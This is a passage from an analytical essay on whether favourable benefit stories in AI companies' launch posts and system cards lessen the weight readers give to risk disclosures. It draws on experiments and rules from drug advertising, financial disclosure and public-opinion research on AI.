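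Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009), who developed the box, tested it in two randomised trials. The control groups received real print advertisements with their usual risk summaries. The other groups received the same advertisements, including the promotional page, but with a facts box in place of the summary. In a trial on heartburn drugs, 68% of people with the box chose the more effective drug, compared with 31% of the control group. In the other trial, 72% of people with the box could state the size of a cholesterol drug's benefit, compared with 9% of the control group. Most of the control group overestimated that benefit at least tenfold.

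These differences are very large, and they appeared with the sales pitch still in view. But the evidence is limited. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports that a German guideline on health information could include only two trials comparing fact boxes with other formats. Both favoured the boxes, but the guideline made no clear recommendation because the trials were small.

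A drug facts box also doesn't prevent argument dilution. When Sivanathan and Kakkar put the Abilify information in one, including minor side effects still lowered judged severity by 0.37 standard deviations, the largest effect among the experiments described here. People may know exactly how often each harm occurs and still judge the overall risk poorly.

Numbers are less ambiguous than words. When the FDA asked 1,069 consumers and 1,080 primary care physicians how many people out of 100 they understood by terms such as "some", "many" and "most", their answers varied widely. Readers may disagree as much about what Anthropic meant when it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low".

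### Doctors reading sales material

Most of these participants were members of the public, while many readers of system cards are specialists. Doctors are a better comparison, since drug companies also promote their products to them. The FDA gave doctors the same information about a drug in one of three formats: a journal abstract, a plain sales leaflet, or a leaflet with graphic design. Some versions described a rigorous clinical study and others a weak one. Half the doctors had limited time to read.

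The physicians judged the rigour of the studies accurately, and presenting the research in a glossy leaflet had no detectable effect on those judgments. The experiment is unusually relevant because it varied the quality of the evidence, and so tested something like the ability to tell strong research from weak. Time pressure did affect physicians' confidence in the data and their ratings of the study's credibility, rigour and importance.

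The leaflet presented the information differently from the abstract but gave the physicians no additional good news about the drug or the company. The experiment therefore shows that promotional presentation does not always mislead experts, but it does not show whether a benefit narrative would mislead them.

Other FDA research on health professionals is less reassuring. When the FDA interviewed 20 of them, some said they spend 30 seconds or less on promotional material for a new drug, though others might spend five or ten minutes on one that interested them. A review of earlier research suggested that professionals may misread complex graphs of clinical data. Notes about the data's limits helped in some contexts, and could make physicians think that less evidence supported using the drug. In all three experiments on such notes, physicians strongly preferred nontechnical wording, so even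 experts may skip a caveat that is too technical.

### From a one-minute advertisement to a 200-page report

The experiments on links apply most directly to AI companies. Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5, which left the full alignment assessment to the system card, closely resembles a major statement with adequate provision. If customers behave like the people who saw the drug promotions, few will open the card, and the rest will miss any risk that appears only there. An AI company is also much freer than a drug company to choose which risks to mention in the post.

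Averaging could affect anyone who forms one overall impression from a card's summary. Being able to reread the written findings probably isn't enough protection, given what happened with the Abilify box. A reader with a fixed requirement is better protected. If an official will not accept a model that meaningfully helps people make biological weapons, one such finding is enough for her to reject it, however many trivial findings surround it. If she judged the invented drug the same way, she would use only the highest severity rating, which is 9 for both lists.

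Companies could separate serious findings from minor ones by rating their severity, as Anthropic did when it rated the sandbox incident low. Ratings might work like the red type in the dilution experiment. But companies assign these ratings themselves, and a serious incident rated as mild could attract less attention than one with no rating.

Matching speech with on-screen text matters little for a document that people read at their own pace, though it could matter for a launch video. The facts box is harder to apply to AI because its figures come from trials that compare people who took a drug with people who did not, and AI developers seldom have a comparable estimate of how much harm a model adds. A table of test scores in the same format would look just as authoritative but would not measure that added harm.

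The physicians' accuracy gives reason to hope that experts can judge system cards well, but it probably depended on training. Doctors learn to check a study for agreed signs of rigor, such as random assignment and a control group. AI safety testing has fewer agreed standards, and even Mowshowitz, who follows the field closely, could not tell what score would have crossed Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons. A legislator's aide with a day to read the card has less training than the physicians and may be just as rushed.

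The drug experiments also did not ask people to judge how well a company controlled its product's dangers. People have less need to make that judgment about a drug, because the FDA has usually examined the evidence before any advertisement appears. A new AI model can reach the public without a regulator's approval, so people reading about its safeguards may be doing some of the evaluation that a regulator does before a drug is launched.

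## What has finance learned from putting promises beside warnings?

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus, as Anthropic did in 2026. The company hopes the document will attract buyers, but the law requires a section on what could go wrong, so promises and warnings reach investors together. Advertisements for mutual funds, which pool many people's money to buy shares and other investments, often show high past returns above a warning that they may not continue.

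Investors also do more of the evaluation themselves than patients do. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces rules on what American companies disclose, but it doesn't decide whether their shares are worth buying. Investors are in this way like people reading about an AI model's safeguards. Finance is also useful to researchers because later profits and share prices can show whether readers were too optimistic.

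### What the rules mean by balance

FINRA regulates American brokers under the SEC's supervision. Its *2210. Communications with the Public* requires brokers' communications to be "fair and balanced" and to give "balanced treatment of risks and potential benefits". Brokers may put information in a footnote only if investors will still understand it. They may not predict an investment's performance or imply that past performance will recur, with a few exceptions such as reasoned price targets in research reports. A broker therefore could not write about a fund's future returns as freely as Dario Amodei wrote about AI's future benefits. In its guidance, *Communications with the Public*, FINRA asks firms whether they balance specific claims of benefit with the key risks of the same product. The rule applies to brokers but not to the companies whose shares they sell.

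The British rule is more exact about what triggers a warning. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms promote investments to ordinary customers. Under rule 4.5.2R, in the FCA's *COBS 4.5 Communicating with retail clients (non-MiFID provisions)*, a firm that refers to any potential benefit must always give a "fair and prominent indication of any relevant risks". The text about risks must be at least as large as the predominant font size, and the firm must not disguise or diminish important warnings. A firm that mentions a risk, on the other hand, need not add a benefit. (The rule excludes business under MiFID, a set of investment rules that began in the EU.)

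The FCA does not want firms to meet this duty with stock phrases. It prescribes no wording, according to *UK FCA clarifies expectations on risk warnings for mainstream investments* (2025), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. In *Risk warnings for mainstream investments*, the FCA cautions that generic warnings can confuse people and distract them from the relevant risks. It prefers statements that explain a product's benefits and risks together. It also wants to support a culture of long-term investing, so it has reason to worry about customers who are too frightened as well as those who are too confident.

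Publicly traded American companies report their profits under standard accounting rules, known as GAAP. Many also publish their own figures, such as an "adjusted" profit that leaves out certain costs. Item 10(e) of the SEC's Regulation S-K, which Deloitte's *Appendix F — Regulation S-K, Item 10(e)* reproduces, requires these companies to present the most comparable GAAP figure with "equal or greater prominence" and to show how the two figures relate.

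Suppose a company loses $10 million under GAAP but reports an adjusted profit of $15 million by leaving out $25 million of costs. It might want the headline "Record adjusted profit of $15 million", with the loss further down. The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), a set of staff interpretations, treats this as giving the adjusted figure undue prominence because that figure comes first, the headline omits the GAAP figure, and only the adjusted figure is described favorably. Printing the adjusted profit in bolder type would also give it undue prominence.

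So the SEC regulates the order of presentation, which the FDA declined to do for the major statement in drug advertisements. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Officials We Are Not Done Talking About Non-GAAP Measures* reports that in December 2025 an SEC official was still discussing problems with non-GAAP figures, which companies use partly because they tend to look better than GAAP results. SEC staff also believe that some non-GAAP figures could be so misleading that even extensive, detailed disclosure would not keep them from misleading investors.

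If Britain's FCA rule applied to AI companies, it would probably change launch posts the most. A company would have to describe the relevant risks prominently in the post itself, not just in the system card. The SEC's rule would be harder to copy because it depends on a figure that every company calculates the same way, such as GAAP profit, and AI safety has no equivalent.

### The warning beside a fund's past returns

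Taha (2019), in *Exploiting Pre-Existing Beliefs*, reviews research showing that share funds that have beaten their rivals generally don't keep doing so, and that much of their success is luck. Fees are a better guide to a fund's future returns because they reduce those returns every year. Yet companies advertise the funds that have done well. In one sample of magazine advertisements, the funds had beaten others with the same objective by an average of almost 6% over the previous twelve months.

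The SEC requires mutual fund advertisements that cite past returns to warn that past performance does not guarantee future results. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, tested this warning with an advertisement for an invented fund, based on a real advertisement in *Money* magazine. Financial Advisor's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading* reports a sample of more than 500 students from two universities. Each student saw one version of the advertisement. All versions showed the same past returns, but the warning varied in strength and prominence, and one version had no warning.

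Compared with no warning, the standard warning had no detectable effect on the returns people expected or on their willingness to invest. A stronger warning said not to expect the performance to continue, cited studies, and added that "strong past performance is often a matter of chance". It lowered both, but participants still gave the past returns some weight.

Taha, who helped run the experiment, thinks the word "guarantee" is part of the problem because it lets readers go on believing that high past returns are a good sign, even if not a certain one. He also draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners assume a speaker's remarks are relevant to the conversation. If a fund company prints its returns in large type, readers will assume that the returns matter to their decision. Similarly, when an AI company puts a scientific achievement next to its account of safety tests,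 readers may assume that the achievement has some bearing on safety.

*Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021) reports seven experiments on the same warning. In the first, 167 people compared two invented funds with equal average returns. One fund's returns rose steadily over 4, 7 or 11 quarters, and the other's had no pattern. Half of the groups saw the standard warning. Across the series, people preferred funds with longer winning runs even when the warning was present. They understood the warning but misapplied it when choosing. A warning that directly described past performance as irrelevant and appealed to scientific research weakened the preference.

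A short warning can help if it tells people what to look at instead of past returns. In *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture*, Newall and Parker had 1,003 Americans choose one of four funds with similar strategies. Each group saw a different warning beneath the list. The most successful warning told readers that although some investors go by past returns, cheap funds do best in the future.

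| Fund | Annual fee | Past return | Chose it with the standard warning | Chose it with the most successful warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 8% | 43.1% | 28.4% |
| B | 1.5% | 6% | 27.8% | 27.9% |
| C | 1.0% | 4% | 16.9% | 23.0% |
| D | 0.5% | 2% | 12.3% | 20.7% |

A single sentence lowered the average fee that participants chose to pay from about 1.5% to 1.3%, when they could have paid 0.5%. Nearly four in five people still did not choose the cheapest fund, which also paid the largest bonus. A warning that described fees as a permanent loss of wealth made no significant difference. Participants who knew more about finance were more likely to chase past returns, perhaps because they were more used to reading performance figures. The same might be true of specialists who regularly compare AI models by their test scores.

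The fund experiments support a narrower conclusion than some researchers' view that compulsory warnings are useless in general, because the stronger warnings worked to some extent. Green's review of 18 experiments on compulsory messages in advertising found that they increased confusion in every experiment, and were ineffective or harmful in the 15 that measured perceptions, attitudes or decisions. The stronger warnings in the fund experiments directly contradicted the mistaken belief, whereas the standard warning was compatible with it. By that measure, a model card's statement that "the model may produce harmful content" is probably too weak, since a reader can accept it and still think the safeguards are excellent.

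But these experiments keep the promise constant and vary the warning, so they show how hard it is to undo a promise. The question about AI companies is whether a promise makes people take a warning about something else less seriously, which these experiments can't show. The warning in a fund advertisement is also about the promise itself, while OpenAI's jailbreak results are not about its protein work.

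Cigarettes, which Taha discusses at length, offer a closer parallel. Under settlements with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), some companies that advertised additive-free tobacco had to add that this did not mean a safer cigarette. In a later experiment, the phrase "additive-free" lowered people's perception of harm much more than the disclaimer raised it. A true, favourable statement made a product seem less dangerous even though the same advertisement denied the connection. The effect may be weaker for AI developers, because a protein discovery sounds less relevant to jailbreaks than "additive-free" does to health.

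### Two funds out of thirty

A company that advertises its best funds leaves out the rest. *Selling the Outlier* (Taha, 2015) describes experiments by Koehler and Mercer in which participants saw the strong results of two funds. When the advertisement omitted the number of funds the company ran, participants reacted as though it had only those two. When the advertisement described them as "2 of 30 funds", participants discounted the results heavily. In one of the experiments, those participants were no more willing to invest in a new fund from the company than people who had seen no returns.

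Participants who weren't told how many funds the company ran did not believe that it ran fewer. Apparently they already knew that there were other funds but did not think about them unless the advertisement brought them to mind.

This result is useful for benefit narratives, which are almost always collections of successes. A reader would learn more from the two black hole problems that Anthropic's 5.2 models solved if she also knew how many the company had tried, because two out of three is very different from two out of three hundred. She would learn nothing about safeguards from that number, but it might keep her from forming a strong impression that could carry over to her judgment of them.

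Taha gives reasons not to expect too much from this remedy. The participants were business students and expert investors, and those below the median in statistical reasoning skill did not respond significantly to the number. Outside an experiment, a large number can also backfire, because people who learn that thousands have used a weight-loss product may take it as proof that the product works. The number also doesn't indicate how much to discount the result.

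Simply telling people that results are unusual has not worked well either. In a study for the FTC, people saw testimonials for a dietary supplement with prominent, strongly worded warnings that the results were not typical. Between 44% and 71% still believed the supplement would help at least half of those who tried it. The FTC now generally expects advertisers to give the typical result as well. For an AI company, that would mean reporting how much time the average health office saves alongside the story of the office that cut a day's work to an hour.

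### When readers notice a warning but don't use it

People can also accept a warning and then fail to apply it. CPA Practice Advisor (2018) describes an experiment in which investors without professional training read a beverage company's press release containing optimistic forecasts. Half of the releases included a 120-word warning not to place "undue reliance" on the forecasts. People who saw the warning rated the information's reliability at 4.86 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.36 for those who did not. But both groups lowered their earlier valuations of the company by about the same amount.

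The researchers concluded that these investors found the warnings informative but had difficulty adjusting their valuations accordingly. Similarly, people in the Cymbalta study remembered serious side effects but gave them little weight. An experiment on AI messages that measured only readers' trust in a company's benefit claims could therefore miss how those claims affected their other judgments.

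### Good works and the value of a company

The experiment closest to the aide's situation varied the good news instead of the warning. In *The Unintended Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility Performance on Investors' Estimates*, Elliott, Jackson and colleagues (2014) showed investors information about a company's performance on corporate social responsibility, such as its treatment of communities and the environment. Some investors explicitly assessed that performance, and others only saw the information. The investors estimated the company's fundamental value, or what the business is really worth.

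Elliott and colleagues found that when investors did not explicitly assess a company's social responsibility performance, good performance raised their estimates of the company's value and bad performance lowered them. Explicit assessment weakened the effect. The researchers explain this with affect-as-information, the theory that people treat a feeling as evidence about whatever they happen to be judging. Someone who has just rated a company's good works is more likely to notice that her warm feeling came from them and not from the company's finances.

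Good works may be worth money. They can attract customers and staff, and perhaps lead regulators to impose lower penalties, so an investor who raises her estimate of a company's value might be reasoning well. The comparison helps show whether she means to raise it. Suppose, with invented figures, that when investors don't explicitly assess a company's conduct, those who read about good works value a share at $22 and those who read about bad conduct value it at $18. If they had deliberately decided that the difference in conduct was worth $4 a share, thinking about it more should not change their minds. If the gap shrinks to $1 when they assess the conduct explicitly, most of the $4 was probably unintended.

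That inference is reasonable but not certain. Asking people for two separate ratings may suggest that the researchers want the two kept apart, so some people could suppress a connection they believe in. A rating of good works also lets people express approval that they might otherwise have expressed through the only rating available. In either case, explicit assessment would be a good way to separate people's answers, but what they think privately would remain uncertain.

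The aide could do the equivalent by writing down what the protein work is worth before she writes her line on safety practice. The experiment makes this a promising habit, though it tested a different task from hers. Elliott and colleagues measured estimates of a company's value, which depends on more than the quality of its safeguards, including many things that good conduct might plausibly affect. Investors have profits and cash flows to work from, so if good works can influence their estimates, they might influence a vaguer judgment of safety even more. But a reader looking specifically for safety failures may be harder to distract than an investor forming an overall valuation.

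### Tone and risk factors in company filings

Markets provide a test outside the laboratory. In *Tone Management* (2014), Huang, Teoh and Zhang studied the wording of American companies' earnings press releases. Companies with good results use more positive words, so the researchers estimated how positive each release would normally be, given the company's performance, risk and complexity, and treated the remainder as abnormal. For example, if similar companies normally use one more positive word than negative words per hundred, and a release uses three more positive than negative, the abnormal part is two words per hundred.

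Unusually positive wording predicted lower earnings and cash flows later. Share prices still rose with more positive wording when the results came out, then fell over the following two quarters. Investors seem to have believed the wording at first and corrected themselves as worse results arrived. Huang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that managers used tone to mislead. Some managers may instead have been sincerely overconfident, which would look much the same in the data and cost investors just as much.

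The error in the study did not last, which is encouraging, but it is discouraging that the investors who moved the prices made it even with money at stake and the accounting figures in the same release. If cheerful language briefly swayed them, it could also sway a legislator's aide.

Risk sections in annual reports are more informative than their reputation as lawyers' lists of every possible danger suggests. The SEC has required companies to describe their main risk factors in these reports since 2005. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), Campbell and colleagues found that companies facing greater risk disclosed more of it and gave more space to the type of risk they faced. Measures of market risk and company value also reflected what companies disclosed.

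In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu measured how often risk sections named particular people, places, organisations, dates and amounts, relative to their length. When risk sections were more specific, the market reacted more strongly to the filings and analysts were better able to assess the companies' risks. This is consistent with the FCA's distrust of generic warnings. It also suggests that a system card that reports rates and incidents is more useful than the general disclaimers that Chae and colleagues found in many model cards.

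None of these market studies examined whether a positive document makes investors pay less attention to its risk section. Researchers could test this with existing data by checking whether share prices respond less to a serious new risk factor when the rest of the filing is unusually positive. A weaker response followed by a later fall would be evidence that the good news had made investors pay less attention to the warning.

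Enforcement over AI claims has so far dealt with cruder problems, such as false statements about benefits. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by claiming that its AI system for taking drive-through orders removed the need for human order-takers, when most orders still needed human help. A ban on false statements is enough to deal with such a claim, but it doesn't address true accounts of benefits that leave readers with too favourable a view of something else.

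### Where investors differ from readers of AI reports

An investor who misjudges a fund mostly loses her own money, which gives her a reason to read carefully and some right to take the risk. The aide is judging a risk that would fall largely on others, including people who will never use the model or benefit from its proteins. Although she has less to lose from a careless reading, she has more reason to be cautious for other people's sake. An investor can also limit her losses by buying many different shares, but a society has no similar way to limit its losses if one model helps someone start an epidemic.

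Also, not every investor has to read carefully. If a few who do notice that a company is overpriced, they can sell its shares, and everyone else sees the lower price. The correction that Huang and colleagues observed probably depended on this. When Mowshowitz finds a weak point in a system card, he can publish his objection, but people who don't read it see nothing like a lower share price. Later events may not correct them either, because a year without a catastrophe is consistent with both strong safeguards and good luck, whereas a profit forecast can be compared with actual profits within months.

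The fund experiments also have a correct answer, since participants do best by ignoring past returns and choosing low fees. This makes mistakes easy to count and leads Taha to argue that regulators should consider banning advertisements that highlight past returns. He reasons that if a warning worked perfectly, readers would ignore the returns and companies would stop paying to advertise them, so a ban would achieve the same result more directly. Fund companies must also publish these returns in their prospectuses, but Taha argues that a prospectus presents them as one detail among many, while an advertisement singles them out.

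The argument doesn't apply to benefit narratives. An investor who knows that past returns don't persist has almost no use for them, but the aide still needs the protein news to decide whether the risk is worth taking.

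## What do experiments with AI messages show about the public?

Texts about AI may affect readers differently from texts about nuclear power, drugs or mutual funds. In several experiments, members of the public read about AI's benefits or its dangers. Most participants read about only one, and few answered any questions about AI companies.

### Good news and trust in AI

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two preregistered online experiments in Germany. In one, 862 people read a short news article about a study in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than doctors did. Some read a "progress" version that emphasised AI's usefulness to society, while others read a "risk" version that emphasised uncertainty, harm and accountability. The researchers also varied the description of the chatbot, calling it warm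 and empathetic, precise and objective, or neither.

Trust in the AI was 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale after the progress version (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.69). Ratings of its credibility did not differ significantly. Gains of about a third of a point in perceived usefulness and intention to use it were not statistically significant after correction for testing several outcomes.

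The 0.43-point difference between the benefit and risk versions applies only to articles that described the chatbot as neither warm nor precise. The published estimates imply a difference of 0.03 points when the chatbot was described as warm and −0.05 when it was described as precise, so good news made practically no difference in about two-thirds of the sample. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that a reassuring description matters most to people reading about risks. Among readers of the risk version, describing the chatbot as precise and objective raised trust by 0.48 points, about as much as replacing the risks with benefits did.

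Neither fear nor hope explained the difference in trust. This is evidence against the affect heuristic, although the sample was probably too small to detect a minor role for either emotion. No participants read a neutral article, so the difference could be entirely due to the risk version lowering trust.

In the other experiment, 868 people read a progress or risk version of an article about AI and labour shortages, then used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces and rated that chatbot. Trust was 0.11 points higher after the progress article, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The article had a small indirect effect through fear. People who read the progress version were less afraid, and less fearful people trusted the chatbot more, which accounted for about 0.05 points of trust. There was no indirect effect through hope.

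Participants had used the chatbot themselves before they rated it, and they probably learned more from that than from an article about labour shortages. The legislator's aide is more like the people who only read an article, because she can't easily test OpenAI's safeguards herself.

(The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. That would have removed about three-quarters of each sample, so they relaxed the rule before analysing the data. Many participants may have been answering carelessly, which would tend to hide real effects.)

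### Good news and support for regulation

People can trust AI more without wanting less oversight of it. An American survey experiment from May 2024 measured both attitudes. About 3,000 people read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of just over 400 words about AI's benefits for health care, work, public safety and education, while others read a similar article about its dangers in the same areas.

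The table shows how far each article moved opinion on seven-point scales, compared with the definition alone.

| Opinion | After the benefit article | After the risk article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have good effects on jobs, health care and other areas | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |

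The benefit article made people more enthusiastic about AI but did not noticeably reduce their support for regulating it. The researchers had predicted that this support would fall.

The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The groups may therefore have differed in patience as well as in what they read, which makes the comparison less reliable.

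Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, asked about companies specifically. Their 2,142 American participants read a positive text about how AI could cut energy use and carbon emissions in buildings, a negative text warning that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does, or no text.

On a scale from −100 to 100, support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies averaged about 42 among people who read nothing. Support was 4.2 points lower among people who read the positive text and 5.4 points higher among those who read the negative one. The paper's abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages, but the 4.2-point fall was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (one-sided p = 0.069). Even if the fall is real, it is small,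 and most of the support remained.

Such a fall could be reasonable, since a reader who learns that AI could save a lot of energy has some reason to worry less about its effect on the environment. But the text described energy savings in buildings and contained nothing about how much energy AI companies use. A reader who concluded that the companies were already careful with electricity would make the same kind of mistake as an aide who infers good safeguards from a protein discovery.

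There is better evidence that good news about one kind of AI can improve attitudes toward another. Reading about AI in buildings raised people's willingness to pay for a chatbot subscription by 8 points on the same scale. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that consumers group very different technologies together as "AI". If so, one company's medical success could improve the reputation of every AI developer.

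In both American experiments, texts about risks shifted support for regulation more clearly than texts about benefits did. This is mildly reassuring about company reports that contain both, but no participant read about both, so the experiments could not test whether good news weakens a warning.

### Benefits and risks together

In March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,936 American adults, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021). All participants read a definition of AI. Some also read a sentence on how AI could improve lives, some read one on how it could endanger humanity, some read both in random order, and the rest read neither. Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

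The average was 2.50 with neither sentence, 2.59 with the benefit, 2.41 with the risk and 2.55 with both. Only the difference between the benefit group and the risk group was statistically significant.

The most relevant comparison for a study of pairing is between people who read about the risk alone and people who read about it with the benefit. Adding the benefit raised support by 0.14 points, or about 2.4 times the standard error by a rough calculation from the published averages. This difference would probably have been significant as the only comparison, but it was not after Bingaman and colleagues corrected for comparing all four groups with one another. The result is therefore weak evidence that good news partly offsets a warning, not good evidence that it has no effect.

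The evidence also concerns support for AI, which benefits can properly raise, rather than safety practice. Unlike the aide's protein post, the benefit sentence included a claim that AI can make people safer. Both sentences were also far shorter and vaguer than anything in a launch post.

Pictures may add to the effect of a message. Images alone made no clear difference, but support for AI was highest (2.70) when the benefit sentence appeared with images of the familiar voice assistants Alexa and Siri. It was lowest (2.22) when the warning appeared with images of Skynet and Ultron, murderous AIs from films.

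*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 2,004 Americans viewed an imitation page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most pages also had an AI-written summary of about 100 words that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries changed what the page emphasised without adding information to the results.

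The benefit summary improved people's attitudes to the product by 0.38 points on a six-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, even though the harms were still on the page. It did not detectably change support for restrictions on the product. The harm summary worsened attitudes by 0.40 points and changed support for restrictions by 0.34 points.

The experiment was about food and water, but its setup resembles a launch post that highlights achievements and links to a balanced system card. It suggests that a favourable summary can shift readers' general attitude without changing the facts available to them. Again, good news affected answers to the policy question less than it affected general attitudes. Participants could not click the results on the page, so those who wanted to check the summary could read only headlines and snippets.

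Position affected attitudes less than emphasis did. Xu and colleagues found that a harm summary affected attitudes more when it appeared at the top of the page than in the middle. The difference was smaller for benefit summaries and was not statistically significant.

### Does one danger distract people from another?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested critics' claim that predictions of catastrophe divert attention from present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Its three preregistered experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks, present harms or benefits. A control group read none.

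Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In May, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result after correction for multiple tests. This was the only sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms, and it did not reappear in the larger June experiment, where the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and not significant. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

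This helps test the limited-attention explanation described earlier. If distraction had a strong effect, headlines about extinction should have made people worry less about bias.

The result is weaker evidence about benefit narratives, because a frightening headline could both distract people from present harms and alarm them. As an invented example, suppose distraction lowers concern about present harms by 0.2 points and alarm raises it by 0.2. Existential-risk headlines would then leave concern unchanged. If benefit headlines distracted readers just as much, but also created a good mood that lowered concern by another 0.2 points, concern would fall by 0.4 points.

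Hoes and Gilardi's experiments included benefit headlines, so they could directly test how such headlines affect concern about AI's harms. The article charts the benefit group's average ratings, but its main text gives estimates only for the existential-risk headlines. In May, they also asked about support for AI governance, but the main text reports no result for that question. The data are public, so other researchers could calculate how the benefit headlines affected people's concern about harms and their support for governance.

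The experiments also concern individual readers, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that they leave open whether talk of existential risk affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. For example, a legislature can neglect a problem even if all its members still worry about it.

The kind of risk in a disclosure may affect how much readers respond. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk had the least, across all demographic groups. The researchers want to build public demand for AI regulation, so they were looking for messages that prompt action rather than accurate judgments. Even so, their result suggests that a vivid story about a cure may influence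 readers more than an abstract warning of catastrophe.

### What the public hopes for and what it demands

Medicine is probably the most persuasive subject for a benefit narrative. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* reports a survey in which 57% of Americans expected AI to benefit medical research, a far higher share than for any other field.

An experiment on trust in scientific news points the same way. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025), 1,491 Americans read about recent advances in linguistics, medicine and dating. For half of them, all three involved AI, and for the others none did. The AI advances earned less trust in every field, but the gap was much smaller in medicine:

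| Field | AI advance | Advance without AI | Trust gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Software that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 |
| Linguistics | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which write and translate | How babies learn language from rhythm | 0.75 |
| Dating | Chatbots as romantic partners | The brain chemistry of love | 1.22 |

These gaps reflect more than the presence of AI. A chatbot that acts as a romantic partner is a product some people find disturbing, while the brain chemistry of love is a finding about something they already experience. The two medical advances are more alike because both might help people with cancer, so the gap of 0.23 between them is probably the best estimate of how much AI itself reduces trust. The experiment did not compare benefits with risks, and Nikolova and Angrisani asked about trust in each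 advance rather than in the company or laboratory behind it.

Most Americans want strict rules for AI despite high hopes for its use in medicine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans are optimistic about scientific advances from AI but want to slow its development without stopping it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), eight in ten want humans to keep control of the technology.

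Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and only 12% wanted less. The people who used AI most and liked it best also overwhelmingly wanted more regulation, which suggests that warm feelings about AI don't strongly reduce demand for oversight.

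People also say they would give up some benefits for safety. Gallup asked Americans whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slowed, or to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Only 9% chose the faster development. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 65% of voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. The institute is an advocacy group, so its choice of questions calls for some caution, but the result is consistent with the other polls.

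Polls like these measure what people want in principle. Someone who supports independent standards can still be too quick to believe that a particular company meets them. A benefit narrative could encourage that belief without changing any of the poll results above.

### Opinions of AI and judgments of a developer

The experiments so far differ in how close their questions came to the aide's judgment of safety practice.

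| Experiment | What participants read about | Question closest to a developer's safety practice |
|---|---|---|
| Silva Luna and colleagues | Benefits or risks | Whether they trusted the AI |
| American mock articles, 2024 | Benefits, risks or neither | How important federal regulation of AI is |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Benefits, risks or neither | Whether AI companies need stricter environmental regulation |
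| Bingaman and colleagues | Benefits, risks, both or neither | Whether to develop, fund or ban AI |
| Xu and colleagues | Both, with or without a one-sided summary | Whether to restrict a food or additive |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Benefits, existential risks, present harms or nothing | How likely AI is to cause harm |
| Nikolova and Angrisani | AI advances or other advances | Whether they trusted each advance |

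Participants in these experiments were not asked to judge how well a named developer tests its models or prevents misuse. The studies in Singapore and of the invented company BrightPathAI described companies, but they measured general trust and readiness to use a product.

No published experiment appears to have shown people an AI company's real report with and without its benefit passages. That would be the most direct test of what the passages do. Without it, any claim about their effect on public scrutiny rests on indirect evidence.

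The indirect evidence gives some reason to doubt that the effect on scrutiny is large, because readers can evidently come to like something more and still want it regulated. In the 2024 experiment with mock articles, people became more enthusiastic about AI but no less interested in regulating it. In the search experiment, people found raw milk and the other products more attractive, but their support for restricting them did not detectably fall.

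But people can want regulation without noticing a company's weak safeguards. Suppose the aide reads about OpenAI's work on proteins and decides that the company probably follows good practice already, but still favours strict rules for AI companies. Her answers to a survey about regulation would not change, even though the good news had made her more lenient towards OpenAI. She might even support regulation more strongly if she thought it wouldn't hurt good companies.

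These experiments also can't show whether good news makes readers worse at telling strong developers from weak ones, because no participant compared a company that tested its models thoroughly with one that didn't. If people group all AI together, as the chatbot subscriptions suggest, good news is more likely to make them lenient towards every developer.

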